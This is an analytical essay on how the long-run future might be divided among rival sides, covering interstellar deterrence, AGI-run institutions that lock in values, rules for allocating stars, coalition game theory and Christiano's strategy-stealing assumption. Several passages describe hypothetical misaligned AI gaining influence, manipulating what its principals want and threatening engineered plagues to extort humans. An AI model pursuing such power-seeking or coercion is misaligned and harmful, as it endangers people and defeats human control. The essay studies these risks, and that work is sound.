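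A defender who misses the launch gets much less warning. Korhonen (2013) roughly estimates in *MAD with aliens?* that sensors as good as the Hubble telescope's might notice a probe approaching at 12 per cent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. By his figures, a one-tonne object travelling at 99 per cent of light speed carries about 20 times the energy of the world's nuclear stockpile.

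Sandberg argues that such projectiles threaten planets much more than anything that can move. An attacker can predict where a planet will be, but a space habitat that fires its engines now and then may be 100 metres from where the attacker expected, so the projectile may miss. He has also considered a giant laser powered by a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output. The laser could boil away a planet many light-years off, but its operators wouldn't know where to aim to hit a spacecraft moving at random.

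That protection depends on how far the target can move and how much energy the attacker can waste. At ten light-years, the attacker's information is 20 years old by the time the beam arrives. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 20 years could be anywhere within about 630,000 kilometres of its expected position. Yet if the attacker spread the whole output of a sun-like star over that region, the habitat would still receive light 200,000 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. The habitat would have to change its speed by about half a kilometre per second to dilute the beam to the strength of sunlight on Earth, and the attacker could then sweep a narrow beam across the area instead. Mobile habitats are much safer than planets, but at this range they may not be safe from an enemy that controls whole stars.

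Sandberg thinks the balance between attack and defence varies with scale. War is very dangerous in Earth orbit, where everything is close together, and harder to wage once people have spread through the solar system. It might become easier again when they learn to travel well between stars. On the largest scale he expects defence to win, because the universe is expanding. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that in tens of billions of years the expansion will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely.

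Whether deterrence would work between stars is disputed. *Colder War*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that it would fail because a solar system's inhabitants wouldn't see ships approaching at a large fraction of the speed of light until too late, making pre-emptive strikes nearly certain. Korhonen draws on the Cold War to argue that deterrence could work. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed provoking a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. The proposal was rejected, partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through.

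In Korhonen's model, an interstellar attacker must identify the essential targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid punishment by third parties. An attacker who is 95 per cent sure of succeeding at each of these still has an 18.5 per cent chance of failing at one or more (1 − 0.95⁴). Judging from nuclear strategy, Korhonen suggests that an attacker may be deterred by the threat of losing between 1 and 10 per cent of everything it has.

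The model probably overstates the danger to the attacker, because it treats the four risks as independent and counts every failure as a counterattack. Survivors might be too weak to strike back, or too afraid of drawing attention. They would have plenty of time to recover, though. Five thousand people increasing by 1 per cent a year would number seven billion after about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says 700, which would take growth of 2 per cent.)

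Korhonen and Gwern disagree largely over what the victim of an attack would have besides planets. Korhonen accepts that a civilisation confined to one or a few worlds is vulnerable, and that its fear might tempt it to strike first, but he argues that a side with hidden habitats or colonies in several systems is much harder to destroy completely. If he is right, the most dangerous time for a division would be the early years of settlement, when some sides can already launch fast projectiles but most of their people still live on planets.

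Distance might not help against every weapon. Jordan Stone, in an online discussion of the risks of interstellar travel, doubts that anything could protect against vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards from where it began. Sandberg considers even this a local problem, because distant regions are moving apart too fast for the collapse to reach them all. Vacuum decay would also be useless for conquest, since it would destroy the attacker's own territory. Sandberg worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas, which are easy to send and could win a side over without moving any border.

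### Keeping values fixed

Even a side that held its territory for a million years might end up with different aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI, like the one MacAskill imagines for a hegemon, could prevent this, but they say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

The values would first have to exist in a form that can settle new questions. A written constitution does this poorly, because its readers disagree about how it applies. A side could instead store a mind, either an AI that holds its values or a digital copy of a human brain, and consult it when something unforeseen came up. Digital error correction would keep the file intact. Suppose a side keeps nine copies of every bit, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks. If each check restores the majority version, an error survives only when at least five copies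 flip between the same two checks. The chance of that is about one in eight trillion if the errors are independent.

The side would also need AI systems that act on those values. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to control what AI systems aim for and do, and nobody has solved it yet. Even a well-aligned system might change its aims as it learned about the world. For important decisions, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore consult a fresh copy of the original system. The copy would need a briefing on what has happened since, which could bias its answer, so the institution could brief several copies differently and let them debate. For routine work, the institution could use systems that it resets often, or that other systems supervise and retest. If each system drifted in its own random direction, a majority vote would cancel most of the drift.

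A vote among copies doesn't help if they all have the same flaw, because a mistaken argument that persuaded one would probably persuade the others. An institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, but it would then give up progress in philosophy. If it also stopped developing technology, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

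The last requirement is protection from outsiders. The main argument in "AGI and Lock-in" assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers back the institution, so that nobody can overthrow it. It could then last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. No side in a divided world has such backing, so defence-dominance would have to protect each side separately. For three sides to have a 90 per cent chance of all lasting a million years, each side's risk of failure from any cause must average no more than about one in 28 million per year.

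Values could also become fixed without any institution. MacAskill suggests in a Forethought essay that people may one day be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and supporters of a political party could make their loyalty irrevocable to prove how strong it is. If such people also lived indefinitely and kept their property, they would go on using their share of influence for the same aims.

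### Fixed borders, changing values

Resources can stay divided among the same owners after the owners' values have changed. MacAskill notes that ideas can still spread even where defence-dominance has fixed who owns what. Suppose three sides permanently hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all territory, and the people of the smallest territory gradually adopt the aims of the largest. There are still three owners, but one value system now has 70 per cent, another has 30, and the third has gone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that institutions willing to keep thinking about philosophy might all reach similar conclusions, which could leave many owners with one value system. A side could also preserve its values perfectly and still lose its share by being conquered.

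A side can also keep its territory but lose its values through competition. It might have to copy whatever practices made its rivals strong, and so give up what it had wanted the territory for. Assadi calls this general result an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He names three conditions that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. Only the last doesn't require the sides to act together. If local authorities can ignore their competitors without losing control of their own future, they can run their territory in ways that would otherwise ruin them.

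His historical example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farming peoples gradually displaced hunter-gatherers from the arable land of the major continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach remote islands. The sea protected the Andamanese as a strong defence would have, and some of them still live much as their ancestors did. But this protection depended on the limits of other people's ships, and the islanders could not stop shipbuilding from improving.

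Assadi mentions that groups whose values put them at a disadvantage could compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe, and only then start living by their values. They would have to give up consumption now for benefits that may be very far off. He doubts we can count on that much patience, and he thinks it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

### Three ways to divide the stars

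The sides' lasting shares may be very different from their starting shares. Defence-dominance preserves whatever division exists when it takes hold, and *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Nobody owns those resources yet, so the rule for dividing them could matter more than anything the sides hold today.

Existing law doesn't settle the matter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate territory in space, but according to Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, some lawyers read the ban as covering only celestial bodies and empty space, not the resources on or in them. *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) compares a first-come, first-served rule with allocation by an international authority, drawing on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for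 the second option. MacAskill considers similar options for whole star systems: finders keepers, an auction, or some principled procedure.

Under a finders-keepers rule, timing would matter far more than wealth. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. One minute of the sun's output is about 40 million times what the world now uses in a year, so nobody could do this without first building a huge industry in space. Once that industry existed, a side with a tenth of the sun's output would need only ten times as long to collect the energy, a few days at most.

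If every side's ships are equally fast, a side that launches a month before the others reaches every star a month before them and gets them all. A late starter can still win with faster ships. Suppose the leader's ships travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and a rival launches a year later at 99.5 per cent. The rival overtakes after about 200 light-years and claims everything beyond. The leader keeps the stars within that distance, roughly one in a million of the galaxy's stars. Of the three rules, finders keepers most easily turns a small lead at the time of settlement into near-total ownership. The winner could be the side that began with 10 per cent.

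An auction of the stars favours richer sides, but how much it favours them depends on the size of the lots. If the stars are sold in many small lots and each side spends all its money, sides with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the money get the same shares of the stars. If the stars are sold as one lot, the richest side outbids the other two, even if they pool their money. Sides may also differ in how much they want distant stars. If the richest side spends 5 per cent of its money, the middle one 10 per cent and the poorest 50 per cent, they bid 3, 3 and 5 per cent of the total money, and the poorest side gets the most stars.

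An agreed quota can produce any division, so the sides would argue about who counts as a party. In a Foresight Institute discussion of property rights in space, David Friedman and James Bennett criticised an international conference for giving each entity one slot when it shared out radio bands. Small nations received large amounts of bandwidth that they could sell. With three sides, equal quotas for star systems would raise a side with 10 per cent to a third. A side with 60 per cent could also cheat by splitting itself into six nominally separate parties and collecting six of the eight quotas.

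| Rule | Conditions | Final shares of sides that start with 60, 30 and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First come | One side launches a month early, at equal speed | 100% for whichever side it is |
| First come | All launch together, and each star goes to a random ship | 60, 30, 10 if ships match wealth |
| Auction | Many lots, everyone spends everything | 60, 30, 10 |
| Auction | One lot | 100, 0, 0 |
| Auction | Many lots, the smallest side cares most | 27, 27, 45 |
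| Quota | By starting share | 60, 30, 10 |
| Quota | Equal for each side | 33, 33, 33 |

Owners could later sell or give away star systems, but MacAskill expects the first allocation to very strongly influence the final one. He suggests making early agreements about space resources explicitly temporary, because nobody yet knows what a good rule would be. But he thinks the sides might then spend enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal.

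### What could undo a division

Earlier periods when defence had the advantage all ended, as attackers found ways past castles and trenches. MacAskill responds that such surprises should stop at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. If defence has the advantage at that point, it could keep it. But a division of the future among several sides would have to survive every new weapon invented before then, and it might be hard to tell when the last one had arrived.

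The sides may well have alien neighbours one day. MacAskill thinks that if some disaster wiped out all life on Earth, there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat aliens as the main exception to their claim that a dominant institution could hold off every rival, because the aliens might already be stronger when the two met. If defence-dominance held against aliens as well, they could take only what nobody had yet claimed. If they ended up with half of everything within reach, sides that would otherwise have had 60, 30 and 10 per cent would have 30, 15 and 5 per cent, so their shares relative to one another would stay the same.

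A more immediate problem is that there may be only one side left by the time settlement begins. A lead in AI could have made one side dominant by then, and countries on the same planet don't have the protection of distance. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, builds its models on three quantities: how long an attacker needs to develop an attack, how long a defender needs to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind. If the attack takes a year to develop and the defence three months, a defender six months behind is ready three months before the attack, but one ten months behind is ready a month after it.

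## Why the chance of winning might equal the starting share

In the gambler's ruin model, a side's chance of winning equals its starting share because every step is fair. Another argument reaches similar odds without assuming anything about the steps. Suppose a side with 75 per cent of all influence faces a rival with 25 per cent. The larger side can divide into three groups of 25 per cent, each using the rival's method of gaining influence. All four groups are then the same size and use the same method, so they should do equally well, and the larger side should expect three quarters of whatever there is to win. The argument applies whether the method is trade, conquest or preaching, and whether one group survives or all four do.

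Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a theorem in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano then asked how far it holds in the real world, where sides differ in much more than size.

### Dividing a fixed total

In Taylor's game, n players choose from the same list of actions. They may not know some fact about the world, X, such as which of several regions has the most fertile land. Each player then gets a share that depends on X and on everyone's choices. No share is negative and the shares add up to one, so the game is unit-sum. It is symmetric if the rules are the same for every player, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

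Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy assigns an action to each member, possibly at random, and the coalition's share is the sum of its members' shares. Taylor's theorem applies to any coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. If such a coalition knows the other side's policy, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X is. With k = 4, for example, 75 players facing 25 can secure an expected share of at least three quarters. The proof takes four steps.

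1. The 25 rivals have some policy, which fixes the probability of every combination of actions they might take.
2. The 75 form three groups of 25. Each group follows the rivals' policy and makes its own random choices, independently of everyone else's.
3. If one of these groups changed places with the rivals, member for member, every combination of actions would be exactly as likely as before. The rules ignore names, so each group must have the same expected share as the rivals, for every possible X.
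4. Four equal expected shares add up to one, so each is a quarter, and the three groups together expect three quarters.

The large coalition has to know how its rivals choose, but not what they choose. If the rivals draw lots to decide where to settle, each group of 25 draws its own lots. The coalition also doesn't need to be better organised than its rivals, since only members of the same group have to act together. If one player wins everything, the theorem means the large coalition can have at least a 75 per cent chance of including the winner.

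A coalition of 60 against 40 does less well. It can form only one group of 40, which expects the same share as the rivals, and the other 20 players may get nothing. The coalition can therefore be sure only that the rivals expect no more than half.

| Coalition's players, out of 100 | Groups the size of the rival | Players left over | Guaranteed expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
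| 60 | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 66 | 1 | 32 | 50% |
| 67 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 75 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 83% |
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 99% |

A five-player game shows that the leftover players can be worth nothing. Each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour share the prize equally. (If everyone picks the same colour, all five share it.) Two players form one coalition and three form the other, a split of 40 per cent to 60. One member of the pair picks red and the other picks blue. If the trio all pick blue, the only red player belongs to the pair and takes the whole prize. If two of the trio pick blue and one picks red, red is less popular, and its two players, one from each coalition, take half the prize each. The remaining cases are the same with the colours reversed. When the pair splits its choices this way, the trio can never get more than half, even if it sees those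 choices before making its own.

The trio's problem is that it has an odd number of members. Two of them can match the pair by picking one colour each, but whichever colour the third picks becomes the popular one and loses. The other two would do better to drop him and split their half of the prize between themselves. In a seven-player version of the game, a coalition of four avoids this problem because it can pick two of each colour. That guarantees it at least two thirds of the prize, well above its 57 per cent share of the players.

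In the example with sides of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the largest side can guarantee itself only half. If it cooperated with the middle side, the two could split into nine groups of 10 per cent each and limit the smallest side to an expected share of 10 per cent.

### Why a small side has no guarantee

Taylor's other theorem is that, for any share short of the whole prize, there is a symmetric game in which any majority can expect to win at least that share. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number split the prize equally. A coalition of 51 secretly draws a number at random, and all its members name it. That number is certain to be the most popular, and each outsider has only a one in a thousand chance of naming it. The 49 outsiders can therefore expect less than a tenth of one per cent of the prize between them, and a longer list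 of numbers would leave them with even less.

A minority can't be guaranteed even a tiny share, because a guarantee would have to hold in every symmetric game, including this one. Copying the majority's method doesn't help, because if the 49 all name one number, the 51 who name another will still beat them. The 49 can get a share only by finding out the majority's number. All 100 players would then name it, and the minority would get 49 per cent. Since 51 people may find it hard to keep a secret, the game perhaps makes majorities look stronger than they are. The guarantee for 75 players against 25 is safer in this respect, because it doesn't require more than 25 people to share a secret.

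Taylor's theorems show that a side starting with 75 per cent should expect at least a 75 per cent chance of winning, and its rival at most 25. The symmetry argument is often taken to mean that each side's chance equals its share, but that would also require the small side to have a way to keep its chance from falling below its share. It has no way to do this in the number game.

These games also assume that anyone can take any action anywhere. In practice, which methods of gaining influence work well depends on a side's circumstances. A landlocked country can't copy a naval power by building ships. It would have to work out how the naval power turned its position into influence and do the equivalent with its own.

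### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano applies the argument to a world in which an AI with aims of its own controls 1 per cent of all resources and humans control the other 99. If the humans divide into 99 groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, humans together should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. This depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for anything the AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence.

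Influence is flexible, in his sense, if the humans can decide later what to do with it. Energy and money are flexible, but a galaxy already full of monuments is not. He adds the condition because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can plan for that from the start, and the humans have to keep up with it while leaving their own choice open.

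The name comes from the mathematics of games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never does any harm. In these games the second player can't have a sure way of winning. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. But the proof doesn't provide a strategy for the first player, and knowing that a good one exists is little use to someone who can't find it. In his replies to readers, Christiano explains that the humans' own AI would find its strategy by the same procedure the rival used, not by watching the rival and imitating its moves.

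He finds the assumption plausible mainly because present decisions can't do much to change what is possible in the long run, which depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but choices made today might change the date by only decades, while astronomical events take many millions of years. So unless present decisions cause extinction, they mostly affect how much weight each set of preferences will carry. Much of that weight comes from resources, and ways of gathering resources are easy to copy. For example, an AI that works for humans can follow the same business plan as a rival AI and pay the profits into a different account.

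Other methods work only for a side with enough supporters. People can strengthen their values by choosing to work with others who share them, but a member of a small sect has few such people to choose from. Christiano points out that a majority can therefore copy this method from a minority, but not the reverse. Some methods are even harder to copy. For example, the obscure rules of a parliament might allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values, and the other side could respond only if it had kept the option of setting up a different parliament.

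### Advantages that a rival cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He includes one of them, that civilisations like ours may exist in computer simulations, mainly because it could make good strategies very strange, and he sees no particular reason to think it would break the assumption. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, traces most of the others to three causes: some aims make influence easier to gather, the total at stake isn't fixed, and people want things besides long-run influence. Each of these violates a condition of Taylor's theorem.

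Christiano worries most that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to control its aims. If every such system ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Institutions could cause a similar problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue things that are easy to measure, values that are easy to measure will have an advantage. He is less worried about this because institutions are still weak compared with the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but most of its influence goes into paying wages and dividends.

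Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, looks for this kind of unevenness inside a single AI system. He measures how well a system serves an aim in bits of optimisation power. A system has 10 bits for an aim if it does as well as a random choice from the best 1 in 1,024 of all possible courses of action, because halving the options ten times leaves 1 in 1,024. Hubinger calls a method of building AI compatible with strategy-stealing if the number of bits has a small standard deviation across the aims that people might want an AI to pursue. A method that produced 10 bits for making money but only 2 bits for improving the world would do badly by this standard.

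His example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who wants the company to make money but presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Suppose Pichai has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it, but is much better at making money than at anything else. He might give it a lot of power to do that, perhaps because Google's competitors were doing the same with their AIs, and his other values would lose out in the long run. A contest between values can therefore be lopsided even when one person controls all the resources and the AI is loyal to him.

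Wei Dai, responding to the essay, doubts that people who want to stay in charge of their AI could keep up with a rival that had no such restriction. A human playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is gaining better positions but be unable to stop it unless he lets a program of his own make every decision. Christiano replies that the human's AI should use everything the rival knows about gaining influence, then leave the human in control of the influence it gains. This would require solving the alignment problem, so the whole argument still depends on the condition that Christiano considers most likely to fail.

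Values can also differ in how hard they are to protect. The simplest description of what a human wants may be whatever that human would say after thinking about it, which requires the human to be alive and have time to think. An AI that only wants paperclips doesn't need humans to survive, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people rely on. Machines rely on complicated infrastructure, so humans might be able to make threats too.

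If a side's AI has instructions to do whatever Paul wants, a rival can change what Paul wants instead of harming him. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under strict controls. Christiano thinks such manipulation might be a worse problem than physical danger, because people would lose much more by cutting themselves off from one another than by shielding themselves from plagues.

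Some values are also hard to preserve across generations. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future could do little to make later generations carry them out, whereas one who believed that later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted only had to wait. Christiano calls this problem the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. It worries him less for the future, partly because he thinks machines may be making most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover from one generation to the next optional. He is also willing to give way to later generations, as earlier ones gave way to his, but that would not reassure a side that wanted its share to keep serving its present aims.

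People may also be easier to win over to some values than to others. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology, such as one that aims to make the universe as complex as possible, might convince more people than a subtler set of values. Its followers could grow in number by persuasion, and their rivals couldn't copy them because the method works only with that message. This danger could affect a contest long before anyone has powerful machines, unlike the danger from badly controlled AI.

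Finally, a side with simple and explicit aims may find it easier to act together. AI systems that could state exactly what they wanted might agree on a precise compromise and manage their 1 per cent of resources as a very efficient coalition. Humans who haven't yet decided what they want would have to agree on who controls the proceeds of anything they did together. They wouldn't all need to unite, because each group would need only as many resources as the rival coalition. But if eight billion people held equal resources, a group with 1 per cent would still have 80 million members.

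Christiano suggests several ways around this. The members of a group could divide the proceeds fairly, keep a vote on how anyone uses them, or hold a lottery for control of the whole pool. A fair lottery gives one member control of all the resources without changing anyone's expected share. He expects such arrangements to work much better among people who have fairly similar preferences and trust one another not to do something terrible if they win. A large but bitterly divided side might therefore do worse than its size suggests.

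### Threats and recklessness

In Taylor's games the shares always add up to one, so nobody can threaten to destroy the prize. Christiano considers a world in which 99 per cent of agents hold one value and 1 per cent hold another, and the small side threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The large side can't copy this by dividing into 99 groups, because a hundred groups can't each get half. He has no strong view on how serious this problem is but can imagine it being a big deal.

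In the AI Futures Project scenario, the two weaker AI systems get three quarters of outer space, partly because they lack human leaders' fear of retaliation. The fractions are invented, and whether extortion generally works is a question for bargaining theory. But the example requires only that the sides differ in how much they mind a catastrophe, not in their ability to gather resources.

A reckless side can also gain without threatening anyone, by using productive technologies that more cautious sides avoid because they carry some risk of destroying the world. Christiano doesn't think this matters much, because it seems far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Few people want to kill everyone, but he thinks there are enough that accidents aren't the greater danger. Wei Dai replied that some people do want this, for example to end suffering, and could build AI systems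 with the same goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

Finnveden adds that small sides have less reason to help prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone. Suppose that some precaution uses up one unit of influence and raises civilisation's chance of survival by five percentage points. A side that expects to have 90 units if civilisation survives gains 4.5 units on average from the precaution. A side that expects 10 gains half a unit, which is less than the unit it would give up. So the large side takes the precaution, the small side benefits too, and the large side's share falls a little. The loss from one precaution would be tiny, but a long contest might require many.

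### Spending on other things

Taylor's players care only about their shares, whereas most people also want to enjoy the present. In Christiano's example, the AI with 1 per cent of resources devotes everything to influencing the future, while the humans with 99 per cent devote a tenth of theirs. The AI puts in 1 unit and the humans put in 9.9, so the AI ends up with 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9 per cent, which Christiano rounds to 10 per cent.

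The same calculation can put a small side in first place. If the side with 10 per cent in the three-way example devotes everything to the future, and the sides with 60 and 30 per cent devote a tenth each, they put in 10, 6 and 3 units. The smallest side then has 53 per cent of the long-run influence.

Christiano treats this as a one-time correction. He suggests counting only the part of each side's preferences that concerns the long run. In his example, the starting shares would then be about 9 and 91 per cent, and the symmetry argument would apply to those. (If one side kept saving more than the other, its share would keep rising, which is the basis of arguments about selection for patience.) He also thinks a majority might recover some of the loss, for instance by taxing savers. The effect of a tax would depend on how the proceeds were used. If it took half of everyone's savings and the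 majority spent the proceeds on present enjoyment, both sides' savings would halve and the shares wouldn't change. If the proceeds went into a fund for the majority's long-run aims, the AI's share would fall from 9.2 to 4.6 per cent.

Wei Dai thinks Christiano dismisses this failure too quickly. If people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long run, even a one-time advantage for their rivals could lose them much of the future's potential value. Christiano says he does worry about people neglecting or misunderstanding the long-run future, and particularly that they might hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seemed a good idea at the time.

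People may also care about how they gain influence, so a side with no scruples could pull ahead of one that refused to lie or exploit anyone. Christiano accepts that strong scruples would probably break the assumption, unless the majority could agree to crush anyone who lacked them. Wei Dai suggests that an AI might choose a method because it involved great suffering, so that nobody with a conscience could copy it. Christiano replies that it isn't clear whether this is possible.

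### An approximation and its critics

Despite the eleven failures, Christiano thinks strategy-stealing is a good enough approximation to act on, though it "isn't really true", as long as one then looks at the ways it could go wrong. He also thinks a large human coalition could do better than copy, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. The majority's chance of prevailing would then exceed its share, as in the number game.

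Most of his readers who answered a poll on the essay's verdict disagreed with it. Of the 23 people who gave a probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, 18 put it below 50 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. The respondents were few and self-selected, but they included Finnveden and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have both written about how such contests might go.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, agrees that if humans had solved alignment, controlled 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting among themselves, they would probably keep at least 99 per cent. But he finds it hard to see how they would get into that position. He usually worries about situations in which people fail to solve alignment and use the AI systems anyway, and he would expect those systems to get most of the resources. The symmetry argument wouldn't help humans then, because it gives guarantees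 only to a majority.

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) concluded that the assumption "may well be false in important ways". He distinguished its failures from arms races and other contests that leave everybody worse off. All sides in an arms race would rather there were fewer weapons, so they have a reason to make an agreement, even if it is hard to keep. An agreement offers much less when one side has an advantage because of what it values.

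His main example is a side with what he calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a side might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser would never do that, because it wants the galaxy's matter for paperclips, and it would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should burn galaxies. The locust-like side has no reason to agree, because it likes burning them. Its rivals also can't copy it without giving up the resources they were competing for.

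How much this matters depends partly on whether burning resources wins territory. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimates an 80 per cent chance, roughly, that defence has the advantage over attack in space, and concludes that doing nothing about locust-like sides would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The discussion also covers a race to launch the first space probes, which could disadvantage anyone who wanted time to think and might destroy a similar amount of value. Carlsmith also suspects that less reflective sides may have an edge, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

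A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that many of these failures could happen to either side. Carlsmith conceded that he was making his case easier by choosing the rivals to good values from among all possible value systems. It would be surprising if none of those had an advantage over good values, but the rivals that actually arise may also have scruples, or frail humans to protect. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

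Two religions, or two states, share most of the weaknesses on Christiano's list, because both consist of people who die, can change their minds and want to enjoy their lives. Starting shares are therefore a more reasonable first guess at the odds in a contest between human groups than in one between humans and machines. The odds could still differ from the starting shares if one religion is better at winning converts, or one state persuades its citizens to save more.

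## Why the values that spread best might win from any start

If one religion keeps winning converts a little faster than another, or one state's citizens keep saving a little more than another's, the faster-growing side's share will keep rising until it has nearly everything, even if it started out tiny. On this view, growth rates decide who wins in the long run, and a side's starting share affects only how long winning takes.

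Some values, such as a religious duty to have many children, directly make a side grow fast. A side can also grow fast because its members want something else and plan far enough ahead to see that they will need influence to get it. Paul Christiano made the case for such planners in a 2013 essay on why the future might be good, six years before he wrote about strategy-stealing.

### Selection for patience

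*The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) recounts Christiano's response to the worry that competition will eventually strip away all concern for others. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and either would fall behind by starting to spend while the other expands unchecked. Christiano therefore thinks competition favours patience rather than selfishness as such. Patient investors end up with more money, people who care about the future may have more children, and people who care how a country will be governed in 100 years will use their political influence for that instead of trying to win today's battles. On this argument, the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who had cared about that distant future all along.

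Suppose two sides earn the same return on their wealth. The smaller side starts with 1 per cent of the total and reinvests everything, while the larger side spends 1 per cent of its wealth every year. The return multiplies both fortunes equally, so it doesn't affect their ratio. The ratio of the smaller side's wealth to the larger side's grows by a factor of 1/0.99 each year because of the larger side's spending. The smaller side has 2.7 per cent of the total after a century, 7 per cent after two and 17 per cent after three. It reaches half after 457 years and 99 per cent after another 457.

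If the saver's starting share is s and its rival spends a fraction c of its wealth each year, the number of years to reach half is

ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(1/(1 − c))

| Saver's starting share | Rival spends 0.1% a year | Rival spends 1% a year | Rival spends 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,196 years | 219 years | 21 years |
| 1% | 4,593 years | 457 years | 44 years |
| One in a million | 13,809 years | 1,375 years | 131 years |

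A side that starts with one ten-thousandth as much needs only three times as long to overtake its rival, but overtaking a rival that spends a tenth as much takes ten times as long. These figures leave out luck, which can wipe out a small side before its advantage has had time to matter.

A side that reinvested everything forever would never get what it wanted, so it must eventually start spending. Tomasik notes that Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space, where the race to claim galaxies has a natural end because the expansion of the universe limits how many anyone can reach. Settlers who wanted to create happy lives could race as hard as anyone until then, and their instructions for what to do afterwards would weigh almost nothing. Even if the instructions slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, the ship would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

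Patience is useful, but Christiano gives two reasons why patient people don't already run the world. First, animals, and mostly people too, act on short-range drives, so power has tended to go to those who happened to enjoy acquiring it. Second, parents can't reliably pass their values on to their children, and a foundation has to hire from the same pool of people as everyone else. He expects both obstacles to shrink if people build machines or organisations that plan well and can choose their successors' values.

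Selection for patience would also operate within each side. Suppose sides with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all wealth each have some members who reinvest everything, and these savers hold 2, 5 and 40 per cent of their own side's wealth. The three groups of savers then start with 1.2, 1.5 and 4 per cent of the world's wealth. Once everyone else's share has dwindled to almost nothing, the three sides have about 18, 22 and 60 per cent. The order has reversed, but several sides still have shares, because selection for patience doesn't favour any aim among equally patient people.

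### The most patient household

Economists have a version of this argument that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1928 he considered an economy of families that live for ever and discount future enjoyment at different constant rates. A family with a discount rate of 3 per cent values an enjoyment a year away about 3 per cent less than the same enjoyment now. Ramsey assumed that no family can survive below a certain income, and that above some higher income more money brings no more enjoyment. Labour is fixed, so total income depends only on the amount of capital, and the interest rate equals the income that one more unit of capital would add.

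Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes. Families with a discount rate below the interest rate would save until they had all they could enjoy, and the rest would fall to subsistence. Several families can stay rich in this version because each eventually has enough, but a value system that aims to fill the universe with something might never reach that point.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, dropped the upper limit on enjoyment and found that the most patient household ends up with all the capital. His households also live forever and have constant discount rates. They foresee prices correctly and can't borrow against future wages. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before.

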